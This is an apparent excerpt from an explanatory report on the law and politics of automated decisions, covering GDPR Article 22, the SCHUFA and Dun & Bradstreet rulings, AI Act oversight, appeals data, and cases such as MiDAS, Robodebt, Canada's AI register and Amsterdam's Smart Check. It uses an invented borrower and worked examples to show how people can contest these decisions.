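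Sætra examines five objections: people may need political activity to flourish, government without participation may lack legitimacy, machines should not make decisions that affect people's lives, nobody could follow the machine's reasoning, and nobody would be accountable for its decisions. He concludes that none of them defeats the proposal, provided that people set society's goals and there are mechanisms for control and backup. He also thinks that some objections to human experts apply less to AI. Estlund, for example, worried that extra votes for graduates would favour the social groups that graduates come from. A computer doesn't belong to a social class, although Sætra notes that human biases often reappear in algorithms.

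But choosing the means also involves value judgements, as it does for central banks. If citizens had to settle every trade-off, such as how much distress to honest households is acceptable, they would be making most political decisions themselves, whereas setting only the broad goals would leave the trade-offs to the box. Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political, so his defence depends on how closely people can control the box.

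*The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who can refuse or disagree, so control may also be harder without them. Sætra has since put more weight on protecting democracy. According to a University of Oslo page about his work, he argues that if human involvement in politics is really important to us, we may need new and stronger defences of it.

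### Decisions that only people may make

Some writers would rule out delegation for certain decisions, however good the software becomes. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) calls these the "non-delegable core": decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. The paper argues that a person must take part in the decision itself, and that reviewing the results afterwards is not enough. One author works in the prime minister's office of the United Arab Emirates, whose AI minister has set a similar limit for decisions about people's livelihoods.

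The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Better software might weaken that argument. Engin and colleagues argue instead that only a person can bear responsibility, so even a perfect system would leave nobody to answer for the decision. They add that the problem gets worse as systems improve, because people feel less able to disagree with them.

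Engin and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that decisions may seem human if people write the rules that the system follows. They reply that rules cannot anticipate every case that needs moral judgement. The second is that another AI system could check the first, but they reply that this adds a step without adding anyone who is responsible. This reply also counts against relying on personal assistants. If a claimant's chatbot writes her appeal and the office's model rejects it, the case may have gone through two rounds of argument without any human judgement. The third objection, which they consider the strongest, is that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge. They concede this, but say that it improves the decisions without making anyone answerable for them.

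Engin and colleagues are right that software cannot bear responsibility, but it doesn't follow that a person must take part in each decision. In their own example of accountability in older governments, a minister answered to parliament for everything her department did, though she never saw most of its decisions. A law could likewise make a named official answer for every decision a system makes, and provide for her removal if too many are wrong. But under such a law, nobody would have to consider the claimant's circumstances before a decision, which matters most when the rules don't settle the case. The case for involving a person is therefore stronger for decisions that need moral judgement than for those that are merely coercive.

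The boundaries of the core are also unclear. A speeding fine is coercive, yet Dutch cameras and computers have issued such fines for decades, and few people would want an official to consider each one. Engin and colleagues leave it to others to set the boundaries in fields such as welfare and immigration. Involving a person can also lead to more errors. The reviewer in an earlier example got 15 more decisions wrong in every 1,000 than the system would have alone. Somebody who believes in the core may accept those extra errors, but should say so to the 15 households. An office could reduce the number by letting software approve claims and requiring a person to make every refusal, since an approval rarely threatens anyone's rights.

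Some harms come from patterns that no single decision reveals. When a platform's software removes one post, little is at stake, but millions of such decisions can change what a country talks about. People could not make each of these decisions themselves, so Engin and colleagues call for an institution that monitors the overall pattern and has the power to correct it.

### What people accept

In 2021 IE University in Madrid published a survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries on whether they would replace some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to their data. 51% of Europeans were in favour, as were 66% of Spaniards, but 69% of British respondents were against. Many of those in favour may have been expressing a low opinion of politicians, since none of them had seen such a parliament at work.

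People seem more cautious about decisions made by algorithm when experiments ask more specific questions. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge decisions by EU politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They rated the process and its results about the same whether politicians worked alone or with AI, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

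In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin gave people short descriptions of public decisions, varying the importance of the decision, the data, the errors, and who or what decided. Participants judged algorithms less favourably when the decision was important. Putting a person in the loop made the algorithm seem more legitimate, especially for decisions such as parole, and did so even when significant errors were likely.

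That last result shows that people can accept a system for reasons that do not justify it. People seem to find human review reassuring whether or not it works, so an agency could win their approval by adding a reviewer who has no time to read the files. Lazar considers consent doubtful when people do not know what they are consenting to, and the same doubt applies when a public authorises a system. A survey would be better evidence of authorisation if researchers first told respondents how often the reviewer catches the system's mistakes.

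## Legal limits, human review and the right to appeal

A reviewer who reassures the public without reading the files doesn't help someone the system has wrongly refused. That person needs contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. People tend to encounter the legal tools for this in the following order. First, a law may forbid the automated decision. If it doesn't, it may require the decision-maker to tell the person about the software, explain the result, have a human review it, answer an appeal, and pay for any damage.

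Marta, an invented borrower in an EU country, applies online for a €6,000 loan to replace her car. The bank's software rejects her application within seconds because a credit agency gave her a low score. She does not know that the agency's file on her includes a €90 phone debt that a previous tenant with the same surname left unpaid.

### What Article 22 forbids

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a ban, so it applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

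The ban has three exceptions. Software may decide alone when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when she has explicitly consented, or when a law authorises it and protects her interests. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can demand human intervention, explain her side and contest the decision. Benefits offices usually rely on the third exception, which leaves the safeguards to national law, so a claimant's rights depend on where she lives.

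German authorities may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the case involves no discretion. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that the state may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm whose workings it cannot disclose. It also barred the state from relying solely on algorithms that revise their own rules without the state's control.

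The EU's AI Act has banned a few practices outright since February 2025, including social scoring. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. An ordinary credit score based on financial records does not count as social scoring.

### When a score counts as a decision

Marta's bank could say that an employee made the final decision, and the credit agency could say that it only supplied a number. The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in its December 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

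SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, the woman would have had no useful right to an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

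The judgment lets Marta pursue the agency as well as the bank, but it does not specify how heavily a bank must rely on a score for the judgment to apply. A bank that also looks at payslips and rent can claim that the score was only one factor. Varying the score and the file separately, as in the benefits office, would show whether the score determines the decision, but only the bank has the data to do that.

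### Has the EU amended Article 22?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, but the article had not changed by the end of 2026. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to data laws, which is separate from the AI omnibus the EU adopted in July. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

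Part of the dispute is over the word "necessary". Regulators have read the contract exception narrowly, so a bank that could use staff instead would struggle to show that deciding by software alone was necessary. The Commission's text would apply the exception even if a person could have made the decision.

In its March *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed signs that member states had dropped the changes to Article 22. This was premature, because the preamble to a draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May still let a firm automate a contract decision that a human could make, even though the draft went back to describing a right not to be subject to automated decisions.

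Member states replaced that draft with an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament did not yet have a position. In late November, negotiations were still on hold until Parliament adopted one, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

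### Notice and explanation

Marta can contest the role of software only if she knows about it. The GDPR requires the bank to disclose such automated decisions, but the bank can do so in a privacy notice that she clicks past. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, is more useful to her. When a lender refuses an application after an automated assessment, it must tell the applicant about the automation and her right to a human assessment.

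Notice requirements work badly when organisations decide for themselves whether they are covered. New York City requires employers to notify job applicants about certain automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found the required notice at only 13. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law also lets an employer skip the notice if it concludes that its tool has too little influence on decisions to be covered.

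Once Marta knows about the score, she can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. When she asked for an explanation, the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet sent her information suggesting her credit was good.

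The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The agency could tell Marta, for example, that it would have rated her acceptable without the unpaid phone bill, and she would see at once that the debt is not hers.

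A counterfactual like this can expose false data, a benefit to which Pamuk gives little weight in criticizing such explanations. But it can do so only if the agency chooses the relevant fact. If the agency told Marta only that a higher income would have raised her score, that would be true, but she would never learn about the phone bill.

Dun & Bradstreet also claimed trade secrecy. The court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person requesting access. A national law may not simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. This protects Marta from a blanket refusal, though she may need a regulator's help before she sees anything.

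American courts have reached different results in cases about secret algorithms. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS in sentencing although the defendant could not see how it weighed the facts. A year later, a federal judge allowed Houston teachers to pursue a claim against secret performance scores, because the scores could lead to dismissal and teachers had no way to check them. The school district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

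The right of access has also helped European workers. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, published by the news site Netzpolitik, describes how drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used it to find out how software matched, priced and rated their work. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems.

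Similar claims could become harder. The article cites a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's proposal would let employers resist requests from workers seeking evidence for an employment dispute. The member states' version seems narrower. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a company could treat a request as excessive if it demonstrates "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm.

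### Human review and the AI Act

Marta now asks the bank for human review. An employee opens her application, sees the same low score, and confirms the refusal without adding anything to the decision.

European data protection authorities say human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. Courts can enforce this standard when they can see what the reviewer did. In a case related to the disclosure case, four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the Amsterdam court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

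The Consumer Credit Directive avoids part of this problem because it covers assessments that merely involve automated processing. Marta's bank cannot escape the directive by having an employee approve each refusal. She has the right to an explanation, to give her point of view, and to have the bank review both the assessment and the decision. But the directive does not entitle her to the loan, and a reviewer who looks only at the score will probably refuse her again. The review can help her only if the reviewer accepts her evidence about the phone bill or checks it with the agency. She can also require the agency to correct the file.

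The AI Act is meant to make review effective before anyone asks for it. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. Under the same article, they should also remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since wrong advice badly misled doctors who had trained to evaluate it.

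High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The duties for these systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, which entered into force on 27 July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, recruitment, law enforcement and similar uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up national authorities.

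The delay may last longer for existing systems. Legal 500 notes that a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Marta's bank could keep its current model for years without meeting the new duties, and would have a reason not to improve it. Public authorities must eventually bring their older systems into line, and the original Act gave them until August 2030.

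Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone who believes that a significant decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the main elements of the decision and the role a high-risk system played in it. Unlike Article 22, this right covers decisions in which a person took part. A benefits claimant whose caseworker signed the refusal could therefore use it, unless another EU law already gives her the same right.

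It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which leaves Article 86's starting date at 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk systems to explain until then.

### Appeals, deadlines and how often people use them

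If the bank refuses again, Marta can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. A benefits claimant can usually appeal to a tribunal, often under a short deadline. In Britain, a claimant has one month to ask the benefits office to reconsider most decisions, although it can accept a late request if she has a good reason. The office also has a month to answer her request for her data, or up to three months if the request is complex, so she may have to challenge the decision before she finds out what went wrong.

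From October 2013, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. It sent many of them questionnaires through online accounts that they no longer used. If claimants didn't reply within ten days, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud, and they then had 30 days to appeal. Penalties were up to four times the alleged overpayment. The state later reviewed 22,427 of these automated findings and reversed 93% of them. Thousands of people had a right to appeal but didn't know they needed it until the state took their wages or tax refunds.

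Figures on the use of Article 22 are scarce. In a 2022 review for the Future of Privacy Forum, Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna collected just over 70 relevant court rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents from across Europe. Their collection omits complaints that companies settled privately, but the total is tiny compared with the number of automated credit checks.

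Records are better for American health insurance, though they do not separate automated refusals from refusals by staff. According to the health research group KFF, people with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023. Insurers changed their decision in 44% of those appeals. In Medicare Advantage, private insurance mainly for older people, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refused requests for advance approval and won at least partly in 81.7% of those appeals.

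These success rates do not mean that 44% or 82% of all refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and they often send documents that the insurer had not seen. But some of the people who did not appeal very likely had strong cases too.

Credit records suggest that many more people could win appeals if they had help. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, about 1,000 consumers reviewed their credit reports with an expert's help. One in five had an error that an agency corrected after a dispute, and about one in 20 had an error large enough to change a score by more than 25 points. Four in five people who filed a dispute got some change to their report.

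### Compensation

Suppose Marta gets the debt removed after four months. By then, she has taken out a three-year loan of €6,000 elsewhere at 14% interest, when her bank would have charged 6%. The mistake costs her about €810 in extra interest.

The GDPR gives her a right to compensation, but she must show that somebody broke the law, that she suffered damage, and that the breach caused it. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach alone is not enough, though the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. Few people would hire a lawyer for €810, and the bank may say that it would have refused her anyway, while holding the records that could prove otherwise.

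The AI Act contains no right to compensation. The Commission had proposed a directive that would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove that an AI system caused damage, but withdrew it in 2025. People have had more success suing together. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court let MiDAS victims seek damages from the state, which then agreed to a $20 million settlement. Robodebt's victims also won redress through class actions, years after the first notices arrived.

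### Britain, Australia and the American states

Britain has reversed the default in Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone, but they must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

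If Marta lived in London, she would have much the same remedies after the refusal, but her bank would not need to fit the decision into one of three exceptions. British law defines a solely automated decision more clearly than the GDPR does, as one with no "meaningful human involvement", but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

Australia has so far concentrated on disclosure. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a new legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and independent scrutiny of the rules in the software. The government accepted the recommendation and consulted on a framework in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act requires organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially helps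 to make. A claimant could not learn from such a policy that software had calculated her own debt, and the amendment gives her no right to have a person check the calculation.

In the United States, federal law gives a borrower like Marta most of her protection. A lender that refuses her must tell her the specific main reasons or that she can ask for them, even if a complex model made the decision. She can also dispute errors with the credit agency, which normally has 30 days to investigate.

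State laws cover more kinds of decision. California's privacy regulations require businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, to meet notice and access requirements by 1 January 2027. People can also opt out, with some exceptions, such as when a business lets them appeal to a human. The regulations define human involvement unusually well. The person must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Much of the data banks hold is exempt because federal law already covers it.

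California went further for employees in September 2026, when it banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on automated management in October 2025. The word "alone" raises the same question as "solely" in Article 22, because an employer could keep the system and add a manager who approves every dismissal it recommends. The ban's effect will depend on how much courts expect of that manager.

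As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act would have given people notice, reasons, a chance to correct their data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed it in 2025.

### When every appeal succeeds and nothing changes

Marta can correct her own file, but she cannot see whether the agency makes the same mistake with thousands of other tenants. Her refusal alone would not reveal whether its model treats older applicants unfairly, either. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes an imaginary city where software coordinates services, prices and police patrols. No single decision is clearly wrong, but the decisions together move resources towards districts that already do well. A resident of a neglected district would have no particular decision to appeal.

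Even many successful appeals may not change a system. Australia's administrative tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings against Robodebt's income averaging, and the department did not appeal to the higher level, where the rulings would have been public. People who won escaped their own debts, but others with identical cases kept paying. The tribunal that replaced it in October 2024 is required by law to publish decisions with significant implications for government policy.

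Organisations can sometimes challenge a whole system. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, which combined data from many agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit fraud. The claimants, who included privacy groups and a trade union, did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged a particular person. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

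Collective cases still tend to come after a government has chosen and built the system. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes a similar criticism of research on recourse, which usually focuses on how a person can get a favourable result and takes the system's target as given. Marta can argue that she deserves a better score, but she has no chance to argue about what the score should measure. People can raise such questions earlier through tools such as impact assessments and public registers.

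### The case against broad review rights

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision-maker. Human judgement is often opaque and biased too, and people who review a good system's output may make it worse. Huq thinks a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might be more valuable. In the bail research, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, which supports his concern about accuracy. The time staff spend reviewing one refused claim also delays other claims.

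These objections apply much more strongly to reviewing every decision than to reviewing only those that people contest. Suppose the benefits office's software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer who reads all the files overturns half of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones. The office could instead wait for appeals. Suppose 20% of the wrongly refused households appeal, but only 4% of the others. Because appellants bring new evidence, the reviewer overturns 70% of the wrong refusals that reach her, and still 5% of the right ones.

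| | Review every refusal | Review appeals only |
|---|---|---|
| Files the reviewer reads | 1,000 | 56 |
| Wrong refusals she corrects | 50 | 14 |
| Right refusals she overturns | 45 | 2 |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 50 | 86 |
| Total errors at the end | 95 | 88 |

At half an hour per file, reviewing every file takes 500 hours, while reviewing only the appealed files takes 28. Reviewing only appeals also leaves fewer errors in total, but 86 households wrongly go without support, compared with 50 under full review. An office that thinks a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful payment may therefore still prefer to review every file.

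The result depends heavily on who appeals. If clear notices and useful explanations persuaded 60% of the wrongly refused households to appeal, while the appeal rate among the others stayed the same, the reviewer would correct 42 wrong refusals and read only 96 files. Total errors would fall to 60. Longer deadlines and free advice could have the same effect, though they would also bring in more weak appeals.

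Huq's alternative would not have helped Marta, because even a well-calibrated model will misjudge her if her file lists somebody else's debt. She knew that the phone bill was not hers, but neither the bank's software nor its employee could have found that out from the file.

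## Public influence over which systems are built and what they aim at

Marta could dispute the phone bill in her credit file, but nobody asked her whether banks should score people this way. Before a system refuses anyone, somebody has decided to build it, chosen its purpose and picked whom to consult. The Federation of American Scientists' memo to US state governments, *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), says that too many leaders decide how to use AI without first asking whether they should.

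### Four ways into a project

If the imaginary benefits office were planning a tool to pick claims for investigation, people outside the project could influence it through an impact assessment, a citizens' panel, a procurement condition or a public register.

For an impact assessment, the project team answers a questionnaire before it designs the tool. The questions cover whom the tool could harm, how badly, and what the team will do about it. The team's own answers determine the risk level, and higher levels bring stricter duties. The assessment can stop the project if a senior official has to approve it and refuses, but usually it leads at most to a change in the design.

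For a citizens' panel, the office draws a few dozen people by lottery, adjusts the draw so that they resemble the population, and pays them for their time. They hear experts on both sides, discuss the question for several days and write recommendations. In 2019, two panels of 18 people, in Manchester and Coventry, considered whether AI should be accurate or explainable when it can't be both. They preferred accuracy in medicine, but gave explanations at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice. A panel can change a tool's purpose if it meets before the office has settled on one, but the office is normally free to ignore its recommendations.

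A procurement condition has more force because it becomes part of a contract. The office could require bidders to let outside auditors test the tool, to give claimants' lawyers an explanation of its scores, and to hand over the data if the office stops using the tool. It can reject any bidder who refuses, withhold payment if the tool fails a test, and cancel the contract later. Amsterdam wrote standard clauses of this kind, which became the basis for model clauses across the EU. But only the office can enforce such clauses, and they don't cover software it builds itself.

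A public register lists the systems that an authority uses, with their purpose, data and supplier. The entry often appears when the system is nearly finished, and publishing it does not stop the system unless a journalist, a councillor or a campaign group reads it and objects.

### A scored assessment

Since 2019, Canada has required federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems. The questionnaire adds up points for risk and, separately, points for measures that reduce it, such as consulting privacy experts or testing the data for bias. If a project earns at least 80% of the available points for these measures, 15% comes off its risk score. The final score puts the project in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75% of the maximum.

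Suppose the benefits office were Canadian and its tool scored 56% for risk. The result would depend on how many safeguards the team could list:

| | Safeguards earn 78% | Safeguards earn 82% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score before deduction | 56% | 56% |
| Final score | 56% | 47.6% |
| Level | III | II |
| Who may decide | A person must make the final decision | Software may decide alone |

Ticking a few more boxes would thus remove the claimant's right to have a person make the decision, even though the tool and the people it affects would be the same. A team earns points for having a safeguard, whether or not it works. No score automatically rules out a project, but at the highest level the team needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, which could refuse.

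The rules require agencies to publish the assessment, which can inform the public only if they do. In one count of 303 automated tools in Canada, 4% had published government assessments.

### What Canada's AI register leaves out

In November 2025 Canada published its first register of AI systems across the federal government. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. They coded what each entry disclosed about the system (its data, the kind of help it gives and how uncertain its output is), the organisation (resources, training and law) and the judgement left to staff.

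According to the register, outside vendors developed 38% of these systems, and Microsoft alone accounts for 46 of them. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and many of these search, translate or summarise documents. About 180 systems (44%) were still in development, so the public could in principle have influenced them before they went into use.

The register is much less useful for working out how a system affects people. Almost a quarter of entries do not specify the data the system uses, and few explain how staff learn to interpret its output. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. A traveller can't learn from its entry whether an officer must search her if she is flagged or can decide not to. Das and colleagues conclude that such a register offers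 "visibility without contestability".

The study covered only the entries, so a department whose entry doesn't mention training may still train its staff well. One researcher did the initial coding and the team settled doubtful cases by discussion, without measuring how often independent coders would agree. The lack of published assessments is less alarming for a translation tool than for a border check, because the assessment is meant for systems that make or support decisions about people.

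The register's most serious gap may be in what it counts as AI. Chinook, software that immigration officers use to process visa applications, is not listed under that name, although lawyers and researchers have criticised it for years. The immigration department says that Chinook doesn't use AI. If that is why it is missing, Robodebt would also have been left out of a register of AI, because it only averaged incomes.

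### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers were already making this choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

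The city built the model with unusual care. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type whose workings people can follow. The final version used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The team defined fairness as wrongly flagging people from different groups at similar rates. It consulted the city's data protection officer and personal data commission, as well as the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

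The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in late 2021. In March 2022 it formally advised the city to stop, according to a summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. The council thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk, objected to the lack of democratic control, and considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The team removed age and other variables but continued with the plan.

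In the first tests, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, even though nationality was not among its inputs. The team corrected this by giving less weight in training to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made errors and more weight to similar cases with Western applicants. Afterwards, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The team also tested the caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

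A pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications began in April 2023, and accounts of its results conflict. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the model flagged more people than intended, was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny, and now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement about performance is hard to resolve without knowing exactly what each side compared.

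The disagreement about bias may be smaller than it looks. If the model wrongly flagged 60 of 800 women and 45 of 800 men, the gap of 1.9 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points. A journalist could then report a gap that a statistician could not distinguish from chance. The city had promised to prevent discrimination, and a pilot of this size could hardly prove that it had done so. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city council agreed the following April.

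The safeguards worked in that the city found the problems before the model had affected many people. But good intentions, an interpretable model and a correction for bias did not produce a system the city could defend. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of subgroups such as migrant women. Bias is harder to measure in narrower subgroups because they contain fewer people.

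Stopping also meant that caseworkers kept making the decisions, with the biases the team had found. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that returning to the old process was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. A decision not to build a system is easier to defend when it comes with a plan to improve the existing process.

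### Letting the public write the rules

Amsterdam asked residents to comment on a system that officials had designed. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, tested whether members of the public could themselves write a chatbot's "constitution", the list of principles that its developer trains it to follow.

About 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The software sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers favoured statements that every group supported, so a majority couldn't simply outvote a minority. In simplified form, a statement's consensus score is the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other that agrees. If 80% of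 each group agree, the score is 64%. If 98% of a large group and 30% of a small one agree, the score is only 29%, even if 84% of all participants agree.

The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half and emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The researchers trained one model on each. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability, but the two had similar political leanings.

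Ordinary people can therefore write workable rules without making a model worse. But the method favours statements that few people would oppose, and participants disagreed about harder questions, such as whether AI should put the common good above individual liberty. Anthropic ran the process, removed some statements and decided what to do with the rest. When it released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had taken one principle on respect for disability rights from this research.

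### What people want to keep

People may also want different limits for different tasks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. The ratings ran from 0 (none) to 4 (everything) and measured how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

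| Area | Average rating | Wanted AI to do none | Wanted AI to do everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more, and people who feared that their lives would become less fulfilling wanted it to do less. Privacy concerns made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for other factors.

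Wheeler and colleagues stress that people want to hand over the work but keep final authority. Some answers fit this, such as one from a participant who wanted an AI to find appointment times but ask before booking. However, only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. The sample was also unusually favourable to AI, with 62% viewing it positively. Participants were also choosing for themselves, whereas welfare applicants could not opt out of Smart Check.

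### Steering development, or leaving some places alone

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that societies can choose what kind of technology they develop. In their view, companies invest too much in replacing workers and too little in tools that make workers more useful. A benefits office could buy software that rejects claims, or software that shows a caseworker which documents are missing and whom to phone.

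One reason for the imbalance is tax. Research by Acemoglu and others found that the United States taxed labour at about 25% or more in the 2010s, but software and equipment at about 5%. Suppose a worker can do a job for $95 before tax and a machine can do it for $100. With tax, the worker costs the firm about $119 and the machine $105, so tax leads the firm to automate. Acemoglu and Johnson propose making these taxes more equal, funding research into tools that help workers, and giving workers a say in how employers use technology. The main difficulty is telling in advance which tools will help workers and which will replace them, because the software that finds missing documents also lets a minister cut half the caseworkers.

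De Zwart proposed a different aim that would not need a new tax. He asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a tool could share many of Smart Check's inaccuracies, but most of its mistakes would only lead the city to send an unnecessary letter.

The historian Jonnie Penn argues for keeping some settings free of such systems. Penn's *Algorithmic Silence* (2021) compares this deliberate exclusion to the rests in a piece of music, which are as much a part of it as the notes. The argument is mainly about the work that automated systems create. People have to label data, moderate content, repair old code and correct errors, while customers and citizens have to fill in forms and chase mistakes. Each system may take little time, but together they take up time that nobody planned for. Public criticism of AI is also labour,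 which companies get for free, and Penn counts proposals for citizens' juries as part of the same burden.

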